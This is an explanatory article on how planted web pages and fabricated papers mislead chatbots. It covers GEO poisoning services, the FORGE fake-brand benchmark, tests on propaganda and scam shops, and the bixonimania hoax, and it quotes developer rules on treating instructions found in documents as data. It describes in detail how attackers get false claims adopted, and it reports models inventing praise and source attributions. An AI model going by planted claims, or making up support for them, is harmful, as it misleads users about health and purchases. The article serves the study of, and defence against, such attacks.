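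where p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the rates for the m related questions. The second factor is the geometric mean of those rates, so a fact does not score lower merely because it has more related questions. Suppose a model always gets the main fact right but answers three related questions correctly 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. The product is 0.216, its cube root is 0.6, and the fact scores 0.6. A test that only repeated the main question would have given it full marks.

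The researchers then tried to mislead four open models on questions the models had always answered correctly. In one series of tests, they attributed misleading passages to sources of low, medium or high credibility, ranging from friends and blogs to academic papers and famous news outlets. Some passages attached true statements to the wrong person. Others contained only true statements about the wrong person, which were irrelevant to the question but exposed the model to that person's name.

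With one such passage in the context window, the models still gave the right answer for 85–88% of the facts that scored in the top 35%, and for 75–80% of those in the bottom 35%. More authoritative sources reduced accuracy more, especially on the low-scoring facts. Accuracy fell much less than in the first experiment, where it dropped to 33.8%, so that figure is a poor estimate of the effect of a single planted document. But one passage still made the models change between an eighth and a quarter of the answers they had previously given every time.

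Fact-checking may not stop planted documents, because a checker could verify every sentence in the passages that contained only true statements and find nothing wrong.

Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. When Qwen3-30B reasoned step by step about its high-scoring facts, its accuracy under pressure from a source fell from 85.4% to 66.1%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer brought accuracy to 90.2%. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring facts.

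In the router example, the model's training data may contain nothing about the router, but it contains a great deal about default passwords and why owners should change them. This gives the model some basis for rejecting the advice, even in a data void. It would have no such basis if the fake manual gave the wrong number of seconds to hold down the reset button, because nothing else in the training data depends on that number. A planted claim about an obscure product is least likely to be rejected when it doesn't conflict with general knowledge.

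### Trust that developers assign

The preferences described so far are by-products of training. Developers also write down how they want a model to treat the documents it reads, and train it accordingly.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the October version (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Quoted text, file attachments and tool results, including web pages, have no authority by default. If one of them contains an instruction, the model should treat that instruction as information about the document and continue with the user's request.

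People often want a model to follow a document, so the rule lets developers and users delegate some authority to the document, either explicitly or through what a request implies. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature, for example, expects the agent to follow the project's notes for contributors. OpenAI asks the model to consider where a text came from and how much the user is likely to know about it. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask first if following one could do serious damage.

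OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the section on that value has an updated chain of command and a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so web pages probably did not gain much authority in the revision.

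Anthropic trains its Claude models on what it calls a constitution, last updated in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, generally favor good judgment over strict rules, and they explain the rules they do impose. Their approach to documents is still similar to OpenAI's. Claude takes direction from Anthropic, from operators (the companies that build products on it) and from users. It should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and then decide what to do based on what the user wants.

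Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and acknowledges that the company's released models don't fully match it, partly because training can't cover every situation. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude.

### When an operator vouches for a source

An operator can make a model give more weight to a source by adding one sentence to its standing instructions. For example, a company might reasonably tell its support chatbot to answer only from the company's manuals, so that it doesn't make up answers.

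Such an instruction presents the whole collection as reliable, including anything an outsider has added to it. If the fake router page is in the collection, it has the same standing as the genuine manual. The instruction may also weaken the model's best remaining defence, its prior knowledge. A model that would otherwise have used that knowledge to object to factory passwords has been told to put the documents first. How far this happens in practice is uncertain, since the credibility instructions in Schuster and colleagues' experiment shifted the models' preferences without fully controlling them.

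Operators can also tell a model to trust a source only for certain purposes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's chatbot receives a customer's saved preferences, and the developer tells it to use them only for matters of style. The preferences ask the chatbot to end each reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The chatbot should thank the customer but refuse a request for free shipping. The same approach could let a support chatbot take menu names and button positions from customer posts while relying on the manufacturer for anything that affects security, as long as the system records where each piece of text came from.

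### Refusing orders and doubting facts

The developers' rules on documents are mostly about who may give a model instructions. A model that followed them would ignore a prompt injection in the router page, but the planted page contains no instructions for the chatbot. It contains advice, which the chatbot repeats in answer to the owner's question. The chatbot can therefore follow the rules and still mislead the owner.

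Doubting a fact is a separate judgment, and the model needs evidence to make it. Another of OpenAI's examples shows where that evidence might come from. A user asks an assistant to apply the new security procedures on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user has delegated authority to the page, so the instructions appear legitimate. The assistant is supposed to stop and ask for confirmation anyway, because they contradict ordinary security practice.

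That assistant is relying on its prior knowledge, and the attacker made the change easy to spot by asking for something outrageous. If the altered page had replaced the address of the company's login server with a similar one, the change would have looked like routine maintenance, and the assistant could not have used general knowledge of security to work out which address was right. It would have needed a second record of the address that the attacker could not edit.

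## How often chatbots repeat planted claims from the web

Marketing firms already sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI assistants will mention or recommend a product. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) acknowledges that GEO can be harmless. A manufacturer that publishes clear specifications for chatbots to quote, for example, is hardly deceiving anyone. On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV, showed a dishonest form of GEO in its annual prime-time programme on consumer rights.

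At CCTV's request, an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, the wristband's supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider used a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to write and distribute reviews by fictional customers and experts. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that within hours of the release of more than a dozen articles, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about wearable devices. China Media Project describes a slower spread, with one chatbot recommending it at first and several doing so unprompted three days later. In both accounts, the fake articles succeeded on a subject that real brands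 write about constantly, which is harder than planting claims about an invented hot-dog contest.

China Media Project reports that three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed them a place in the top three on any AI platform. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that China's whole GEO market, including honest work, was worth 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) last year.

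According to Cheng, ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply is compatible with what CCTV showed, because a model can reason well from false pages.

The broadcast followed one product that succeeded, so it gives no idea of how often the method works.

### A fake brand in real search results

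Luo and Chen built a benchmark called FORGE to measure how often models recommend a fake product after reading pages that promote it. They chose 225 types of product and service, 15 in each of 15 categories, ranging from phones and skincare to restaurants in Shenzhen. In April 2026, they ran a live web search for each type, discarded videos and broken pages, and saved the first ten remaining results. They used saved copies so that every model read the same pages and no fake brand got onto the real web.

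They then edited the top three pages, replacing the most prominent real brand in each with an invented one and leaving the web address, ranking and remaining text unchanged. In the pages about screen protectors, for example, "Langyu" replaced a real brand. Finally, they gave all ten pages to a model and asked it to recommend five products.

The fooled rate is the share of test cases in which a model's answer recommends the planted fake. Each case is one model answering about one product:

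fooled rate = cases in which the answer names the fake brand / (number of models × number of products)

Together, the 12 models named the fake brand in 1,154 of 2,700 cases (42.7%). GPT-5.4 did so for 47 of the 225 products (20.9%). These figures cover only the answers users see, so a fake brand that appears only in a model's reasoning is not counted.

Luo and Chen found almost no sign that searching answers for the fake brand's name had counted warnings as recommendations. In the cases where a model was fooled, the fake brand was in the numbered list of recommendations 99% of the time and at the top 57% of the time. When the models read the unaltered pages, none of 275 answers contained a fake brand.

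Swapping a name is a fairly mild attack, since GEO firms write entire reviews. For 75 of the products, Luo and Chen therefore also replaced the full text of the top three pages with AI-written articles praising the fake, each with an address on the same site as the page it replaced.

| Model | Fooled rate, brand name swapped (225 products) | Fooled rate, whole article fake (75 products) |
|---|---|---|
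| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 73.8% | 99% |

The fake articles worked better on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because that model is more likely to discount machine-written text. The second column is probably closer to what a GEO firm's customers pay for, although those firms also have to get their articles to the top of the results.

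### Restaurants and phones

The effect of the same swap varied widely by product category. On average, the models recommended the fake in 81.7% of dining cases but only 22.8% of phone and computer cases. GPT-5.4 named a fake restaurant for 14 of the 15 kinds of dining and a fake brand for one of the 15 phone and computer products. Rates were also high for personal services (60.6%) and dietary supplements (60.0%), and fairly low for home appliances (30.0%).

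Luo and Chen's explanation is prior knowledge. Models know the main phone brands from training and can fall back on them, but their knowledge of barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen is thin. To test this, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and then measured how far the models' lists agreed. For two lists A and B, agreement is the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

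J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two models each name five phone brands and have four in common, they name six different brands in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. If they each name five restaurants and have one in common, J is 1/9, or 0.11. Across the 15 categories, the models recommended the fake less often where they agreed more, with a correlation of −0.65 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

Another possible reason is that retrieved pages about dining rarely give the same restaurant the most prominent spot. In a typical set of ten pages, nine different restaurants took that spot, compared with about seven brands in a set about phones and computers. A fake name on three pages therefore appears more often than almost every genuine restaurant, and Schuster and colleagues' experiment with repeated tables suggests that models give repetition a lot of weight. When Luo and Chen compared the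 two explanations in four models, the variety of genuine brands in a category's pages predicted the fooled rate somewhat better than how closely a model's own list matched other models' lists.

The order of the categories was the same in English. On English pages about smartphones, skincare and San Francisco restaurants, the average fooled rates were 43%, 58% and 87%. Some individual models changed much more. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash, which had been fooled least often in Chinese, rose 38 points to about 60% across the three categories. The ranking in the table is therefore not a reliable guide for a company choosing a model for an English-speaking market.

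### One page at the top

It would be hard for an attacker to get three fake pages to the top of a search. Luo and Chen tested single altered pages on the six open-weight models and 45 digital products. When the altered page ranked first, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral each recommended the fake for 12 of the 45 products (27%), but two of the Qwen models did so for only one (2%). When the page ranked anywhere from second to tenth, the six models recommended the fake for an average of between 1% and 4% of products.

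Some models were exceptions to that average. With the altered page in third place, GLM-4.6V-Flash still recommended the fake in 13% of cases and Ministral in 11%. Overall, though, the first page had far more influence than the rest.

The title *One Polluted Page Is Enough* is therefore true of some models some of the time. Luo and Chen did not run the single-page test on any of the commercial models. They ran it only on digital products, the group for which models best resisted planted claims, so models might well repeat claims from a single page about a restaurant more often.

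Altering more pages raised the rate quickly. With five of the ten pages altered, the six models recommended the fake in 27% to 78% of cases. With all ten altered, they recommended it in 44% to 100%. The altered pages still mentioned genuine brands, which may be why the most resistant model, Qwen3.6-27B, left the fake out of more than half of its lists even then.

The first search result is also the most likely to be a page that anyone can write. User-written pages took first place in about half of Luo and Chen's searches, but held only about a quarter of second and third places and 19% of lower places. News media and brands' own websites together took first place in 19% of searches. Luo and Chen counted little-known sites as shops, which affects some of these figures. If anyone could write on all of those sites, user-written pages would hold first place in 67% of searches.

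An attacker may not need to outrank a popular forum thread, because many forums let any member add a reply. In the closest equivalent in FORGE, Luo and Chen inserted a short promotional paragraph into the middle of each of the top three pages and left the genuine brands in place. The average fooled rate was 25%, lower than for a swapped name, but it varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 did not recommend the fake for any of the 75 products, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 61% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 68%.

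### Size, reasoning and invented praise

Larger models don't reliably do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Luo and Chen conclude that the larger model in a family is often more vulnerable. Their figures only weakly support this, because the smallest of the three Qwen models did worst, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost level. The commercial models did better than the open ones on average, but the open model Qwen3.6-27B beat three of the six commercial models.

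Luo and Chen switched reasoning on and off in two models, and both were fooled more often when they reasoned before answering. Turning reasoning off lowered the fooled rate by 18 points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 points in GLM-4.6V-Flash. Both are small models, so larger ones may behave differently. Luo and Chen suggest that reasoning over a set of altered pages tends to lead a model to accept the false claim.

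When one of the six open-weight models noticed the fake brand and rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it recommended the brand. Reasoning for longer may help a model catch a fake, or a model that has already found something odd may have more to write about. Luo and Chen did not test whether making a model reason for longer would reduce how often it is fooled.

Models that recommended the fake also tended to praise its reputation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that Langyu's screen protectors had survived repeated drop tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro called the brand the king of value and reputation. The altered pages contained neither claim. Luo and Chen counted how often 14 stock phrases about popularity and reputation appeared in the models' answers. The phrases appeared 1.5 to 11 times as often in answers that recommended the fake as in answers that did not. The models probably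 didn't invent all of them, because genuine product reviews are full of the same phrases. But a shopper who reads that a brand is a favourite on technical forums will reasonably assume the chatbot found this somewhere.

### From saved pages to a live search

FORGE assumes that a model has retrieved a planted claim and measures how often the model then adopts it. If a firm got its three pages to the top for only 5% of the relevant searches, FORGE's average adoption rate of 42.7% would mean that about 2% of the people who ask see the recommendation. FORGE's results don't show whether 5% is realistic.

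The models in FORGE also had no way to look anything up. Luo and Chen told them to recommend products directly from the pages supplied, whereas a live assistant might search for "Langyu", find nothing and drop it. But a paid firm would look for the most persuasive wording, which Luo and Chen did not try to do. None of the four defences they tried solved the problem. The makers of the commercial models have since released newer ones.

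### Foreign propaganda

Live chatbots did much better in a test of political falsehoods that NPR, the American public radio network, published in August 2026 as *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). For the test, researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR put the questions to six chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI, and to four search engines, including Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

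One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise, and Gemini's answer also attributed the story to a Russian disinformation campaign.

Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The rest, nearly a fifth, fell in between. The search engines failed 18 times out of 120 (15%), although NPR's standard for them was easier to meet. A page of search results failed only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information.

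The search engines also produced 62 AI summaries, which debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's did better than Bing's but worse than Google's.

Google objected that many of the answers NPR marked as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. It had given much the same defense after the hot-dog test.

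Some chatbots also got their sources wrong. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine.

### Fake shops

In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested how often chatbots send shoppers to the wrong websites, such as fake shops. A fake shop is a kind of planted document, although its owner may have built it mainly to deceive people or search engines. Podqi's staff asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, ranging from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. They asked, for example, which websites were best for buying a brand and whether it shipped abroad (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

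Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, an article for a Russian security news site, that risky sites appeared in about 9% of 6,795 chatbot answers. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or was an abandoned web address. An abandoned address does no harm until a fraudster registers it, but after that, any chatbot that still recommends it sends customers to the fraudster.

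Podqi's count of answers that mentioned a risky site includes the 9% that warned against it. Another 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, and 34% mentioned it without a warning. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often of the three chatbots, in 24% of its answers that included such a site.

Chatbots included a risky site in 16% of their answers to questions about international delivery and regional shops. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Well-known brands had about half as many problems as small ones, which fits FORGE's results for phones and restaurants.

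A well-known brand can lose that protection when its own website goes away. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent business, scammers built copies of its shop, which appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Researchers suspect deliberate poisoning, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*. But the copies may have appeared without it, because people kept asking for the brand when the genuine site was no longer there to rank first.

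Podqi sells protection against the problem it was measuring, so it has an interest in reporting high numbers. It used prepared questions rather than real shoppers' conversations, and did not measure how many people visited the sites or lost money. The share of answers that included a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between its two rounds, both in September.

### Why the rates differ

A chatbot that looks up the monastery in Kyiv can find reports of the Russian attack and articles that debunk the false version. NewsGuard had identified every story in NPR's test as false before NPR asked about it. By contrast, no article explains that Langyu screen protectors do not exist.

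Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel also describes, suggests that fact-checks make a large difference. The models they studied rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. The share they failed to reject was more than three times as high without a fact-check (24% against 7%). Fact-checkers may choose more blatant falsehoods, which models would find easier to reject anyway, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

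The questions also differed because each of NPR's contained one false claim that a chatbot could reject outright, while a request for five screen protectors contains none. A fake brand needs only one of the five places on the list to appear in the answer.

In FORGE's main test, the first three pages the model read all included the fake brand. The chatbots in the NPR and Podqi tests ran their own searches, and when a search missed the false pages, the result counted as a success for the chatbot. Low failure rates in live tests can therefore come from good search engines as much as from models that reject false claims. It is also hard to say why Perplexity did worse than Gemini, because the two differ in both search system and model.

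How a study scores answers can change the reported rate several times over. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft reports finding malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 AI-generated answers to questions such as how to log in to a brand's website. Podqi's figure was about five times as high, but it included abandoned addresses and sellers of suspected fakes, while Netcraft counted only sites that attackers controlled. Of the more than 20,000 links in the answers Netcraft examined, 0.28% were malicious. Perplexity performed worst in both tests.

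Some wrong answers don't come from planted pages. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs describes making up a brand called Xarumei and asking several chatbots 56 questions about it. In an early phase, Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi, while two versions of ChatGPT got 53 or 54 right. FORGE's check with unaltered pages largely rules out such errors. Podqi's count includes some of them, because the chatbots occasionally invented regional shops for brands that had none.

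## How a false claim gains authority as it is passed on

The tests described so far cover only the chatbot's answer. But people reuse answers in reports, articles and web pages, which other people and other models then read. A claim from one planted page can acquire a journal reference, and it looks better supported each time someone repeats it. The best-documented example is bixonimania, a skin condition invented in 2024 by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues.

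### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she was teaching students where language models get their data and wanted a case they could follow through the whole system. She invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light. According to La Nación (2026), she chose a name ending in "mania", a psychiatric term, so that any health professional would realise the name could not belong to an eye complaint.

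The name first appeared in March 2024 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish a blog. After two posts there, the team uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 26 April, and *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024) on 6 May. All the authors are fictional, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

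The April preprint describes software that detects the condition from photographs with 92% accuracy, but it also includes the words "this entire paper is made up". The May preprint reports a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, for funding. A specialist would also notice that the wavelengths given for blue light, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red, and that the May preprint assigns patients to skin types Q to Z on a scale that only has types I to VI.

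Neither abstract contains the admission that the study is fake. A search system that gives a model only the abstract, or cuts the paper into passages, can therefore pass on the claims without the admission.

The preprints also cite support that does not exist. The April preprint cites a "Bixonimania Research Foundation" in an entry that is labelled as fictional and links to the hoax's own Medium account. Other references have "bixonimania" in their titles and are dated 2022 or 2023, before anyone had coined the word. Someone who only skimmed the reference lists might conclude that a small field of research existed.

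### The first answers

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Perplexity said that it affected one person in 90,000, according to La Nación.

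Some of the April answers came before the 26th, so the preprints can't explain them. The disease then existed only in the Medium posts and any other mentions the team had scattered online, which Osmanovic Thunström had expected to be too few for chatbots to pick up even the name. The fake university and the scientific format were evidently unnecessary for these earliest answers, because the invented word had created a data void that a blog post was enough to fill. Accounts that begin with the preprints leave this out. For example, Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that chatbots began discussing the condition within weeks of the team uploading the studies.

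Perplexity's answer probably drew on a preprint, since its figure of one in 90,000 appears in the April abstract. An unusual figure like this can help trace a claim, because two writers are unlikely to invent it independently.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the results largely to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. But as with the hot-dog article, the first answers appeared too soon to have come from training, so live search is a more likely explanation. By 2026, some models could also have learned the name in training.

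### A journal repeats the claim

On 27 November 2024 the claim reached *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal published by Springer Nature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients at an Indian hospital for periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. They found that patients with severe pigmentation averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with a mild form. In their discussion, they argue that screen time makes the condition worse, then cite the May preprint in describing bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure".

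The claim became stronger when Banchhor and colleagues repeated it. The preprint had called for further research into the mechanism, but they wrote that such research was under way. The disease also didn't fit their subject well, because its main symptom was a pink tint and their table of patients' pigmentation includes no pink. Their sentence doesn't mention that the source was a preprint or that its participants were made up. The only hint is in the reference list, where the preprint's full title describes the study as "an RCT with an r-BS design".

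Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the hoax had not read it, which is hard to dispute. How the reference got into the article is less clear. The scientists could have found it through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles, or a chatbot could have suggested it. Osmanovic Thunström sees the growing number of fake references in academic papers as a sign that researchers rely on AI without looking at the sources, but there is no public evidence that this happened here.

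Peer review did not catch the reference, and it has missed much worse problems. In September 2026 *Cureus* retracted a systematic review, which is supposed to collect and assess the existing studies on a question. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), 25 of the 35 studies in the review matched no identifiable publication and were labelled "[Placeholder]" in its tables.

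Jokes can also enter the medical literature without a chatbot being involved. Retraction Watch (2025) describes a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Investigators believed the images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition with the same name, and the journal retracted the case report.

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the *Cureus* article made models more likely to treat bixonimania as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is an impression, since she gave no before-and-after measurement. It does fit what Schuster and colleagues found about named sources and repetition, and what Omar and colleagues found about professional medical notes.

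### Two years later

The answers depended on how people asked. Osmanovic Thunström said that when someone described pink eyelids, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A question that used the name led the chatbot directly to the pages about the hoax, much as the question about Trump and rabies did.

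The chatbots' answers also changed from day to day. In March 2026, the journal *Nature*, which was investigating the case, asked ChatGPT about bixonimania and got the answer that it was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, the answer was that the disease was real, Tangermann reports. The model may have retrieved different pages, or none, on the two occasions. Either way, one sensible answer from a chatbot is little evidence of how it will answer the next person.

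Other chatbots became more cautious without denying that the disease existed. La Nación quotes Copilot as saying that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity as calling it an emerging term. Both answers suggest that doctors may soon recognise the disease.

OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Google said it had always been open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises people to consult qualified professionals on medical matters. That advice is reasonable, but professionals read the same literature, and dermatologists repeated the claim in *Cureus*.

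*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and to a loss of confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice does not contain the word "bixonimania", so a person or model searching for that word could easily miss it.

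Preprints.org withdrew the May preprint on 10 April and has also taken down the April one. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives fabricated content as the reason. By then the preprints had been online almost two years, and withdrawing them did not change the answers people had already read, saved or copied.

### One origin, three sources

Before the retraction, someone looking into bixonimania could have found a blog, a scientific paper and a journal article that all described it as real. They all led back to the same people in Gothenburg:

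```
Research team invents bixonimania
 |
 +--> posts on Medium ----------------------> looks like source 1
 |
 +--> preprint -----------------------------> looks like source 2
        |
        +--> Cureus article cites preprint -> looks like source 3
```

In circular citation, repetitions of a claim end up serving as evidence for it. A chatbot can contribute by reading a preprint and stating its claim as fact. If someone then puts the answer on a health website, crediting the chatbot or nobody, the next model to search may find both the website and the preprint and treat them as two sources that agree. For bixonimania, the public record shows the hoax reaching chatbots and a journal separately, but it does not show a chatbot's answer becoming a published source in this way.

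Probability theory shows how much difference it makes whether sources are independent. Let L be how many times more likely a source is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. For three independent sources,

odds after reading = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks an unfamiliar disease has a 1% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each source is 8 times as likely to report the disease if it is real as if it is not (L = 8). One source raises the odds to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. Three independent sources raise them to 512 to 99, or about 84%. But if the second and third sources merely copy the first, they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so their L is 1 and the probability stays at about 7%.

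A journal article should count for more than a mere copy of a claim, because its authors and reviewers are supposed to check the claim before repeating it. Banchhor and colleagues did not study bixonimania themselves, so their article could add new evidence only through that check, which nobody seems to have done.

The *Cureus* sentence shares little wording with the preprint, so software that removes copies would probably keep both. A system could recognise their common origin only by following the article's reference to the preprint.

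### How an answer loses its source

Gemini's answer that bixonimania "is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light" reads like a textbook sentence about conjunctivitis. From such a sentence alone, a reader can't tell whether the claim is supported by thousands of studies or a single blog post.

When a model answers from a search, its context window usually contains the record of where a claim came from. The model could state, for example, that it found only one paper on a condition and that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. Fluent answers tend to leave this out. Links under the answer restore some of the information, but a list of three links does not show that one page took its claim from another.

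Each further summary can leave out more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents that includes this case. The description in its entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, ends with the label "AI generated". It mentions the fake papers but not the Medium posts, so a reader would naturally assume that the papers explain all the answers. It also describes the harm to health as clear but identifies no one who was harmed. The page carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but someone who copies the paragraph and credits the OECD leaves out both the warning and the label.

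The source of a claim can also be lost in a software project. For example, if a coding agent writes a planted recommendation into the project's files, the recommendation may later look like the team's own decision.

### Whether readers check

Goodman and Rashid (2026), of the University of Cambridge, argue that people can work out what is trustworthy if they think critically and check claims for themselves. Anyone who read the May preprint as far as the study design would have discovered the hoax.

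Few people seem to open the sources cited in AI summaries. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, tracked the web browsing of 900 adults in the United States who had agreed to share it. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

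That 1% covers all searches, including many trivial ones that nobody would bother to check. People may be more careful about a diagnosis, and they may behave differently with a chatbot than with a search page. The figure is also more than a year and a half old. Still, it is too low to assume that a link under an answer works as a safeguard.

Even a reader who clicked a link to the *Cureus* article might have missed the hoax. The article was a real study in a peer-reviewed journal, with the sentence about bixonimania in its discussion. To find the hoax, the reader had to follow the reference to the preprint and read past an abstract that looked genuine. Banchhor and colleagues had professional reasons to read the preprint properly, but apparently did not read that far.

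### Whether the experiment was ethical

The main objection to planting false medical papers is that the people who might be harmed never agreed to take part. The April preprint claimed that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with an eye infection who got this advice from a chatbot might have bought the glasses and put off seeing a doctor. The team had no way to find or warn such a person. The team also added false material to a server that other researchers use.

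Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the team had consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The team also got advice on ethics, chose a mild condition and filled the papers with jokes. But the jokes could protect only people who opened the papers, and the experiment was about what happens when people rely on a chatbot instead.

A private test on saved web pages, like Luo and Chen's, would have avoided the risk to patients, but it could not have shown that a journal would publish the claim or that the claim would stay in the literature for 16 months. Osmanovic Thunström also argues that others could use the same method maliciously, which is a reason to find out whether it works. But the team had much of its answer within weeks. It could have asked the server to withdraw the preprints then, although *Cureus* would probably never have cited them if they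 had been withdrawn.

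## How planted text gets into training data

Chatbots probably first found bixonimania through live search, but planted text can also reach a model through training. It first has to get through several programs that discard most text from the web.

### From web page to training set

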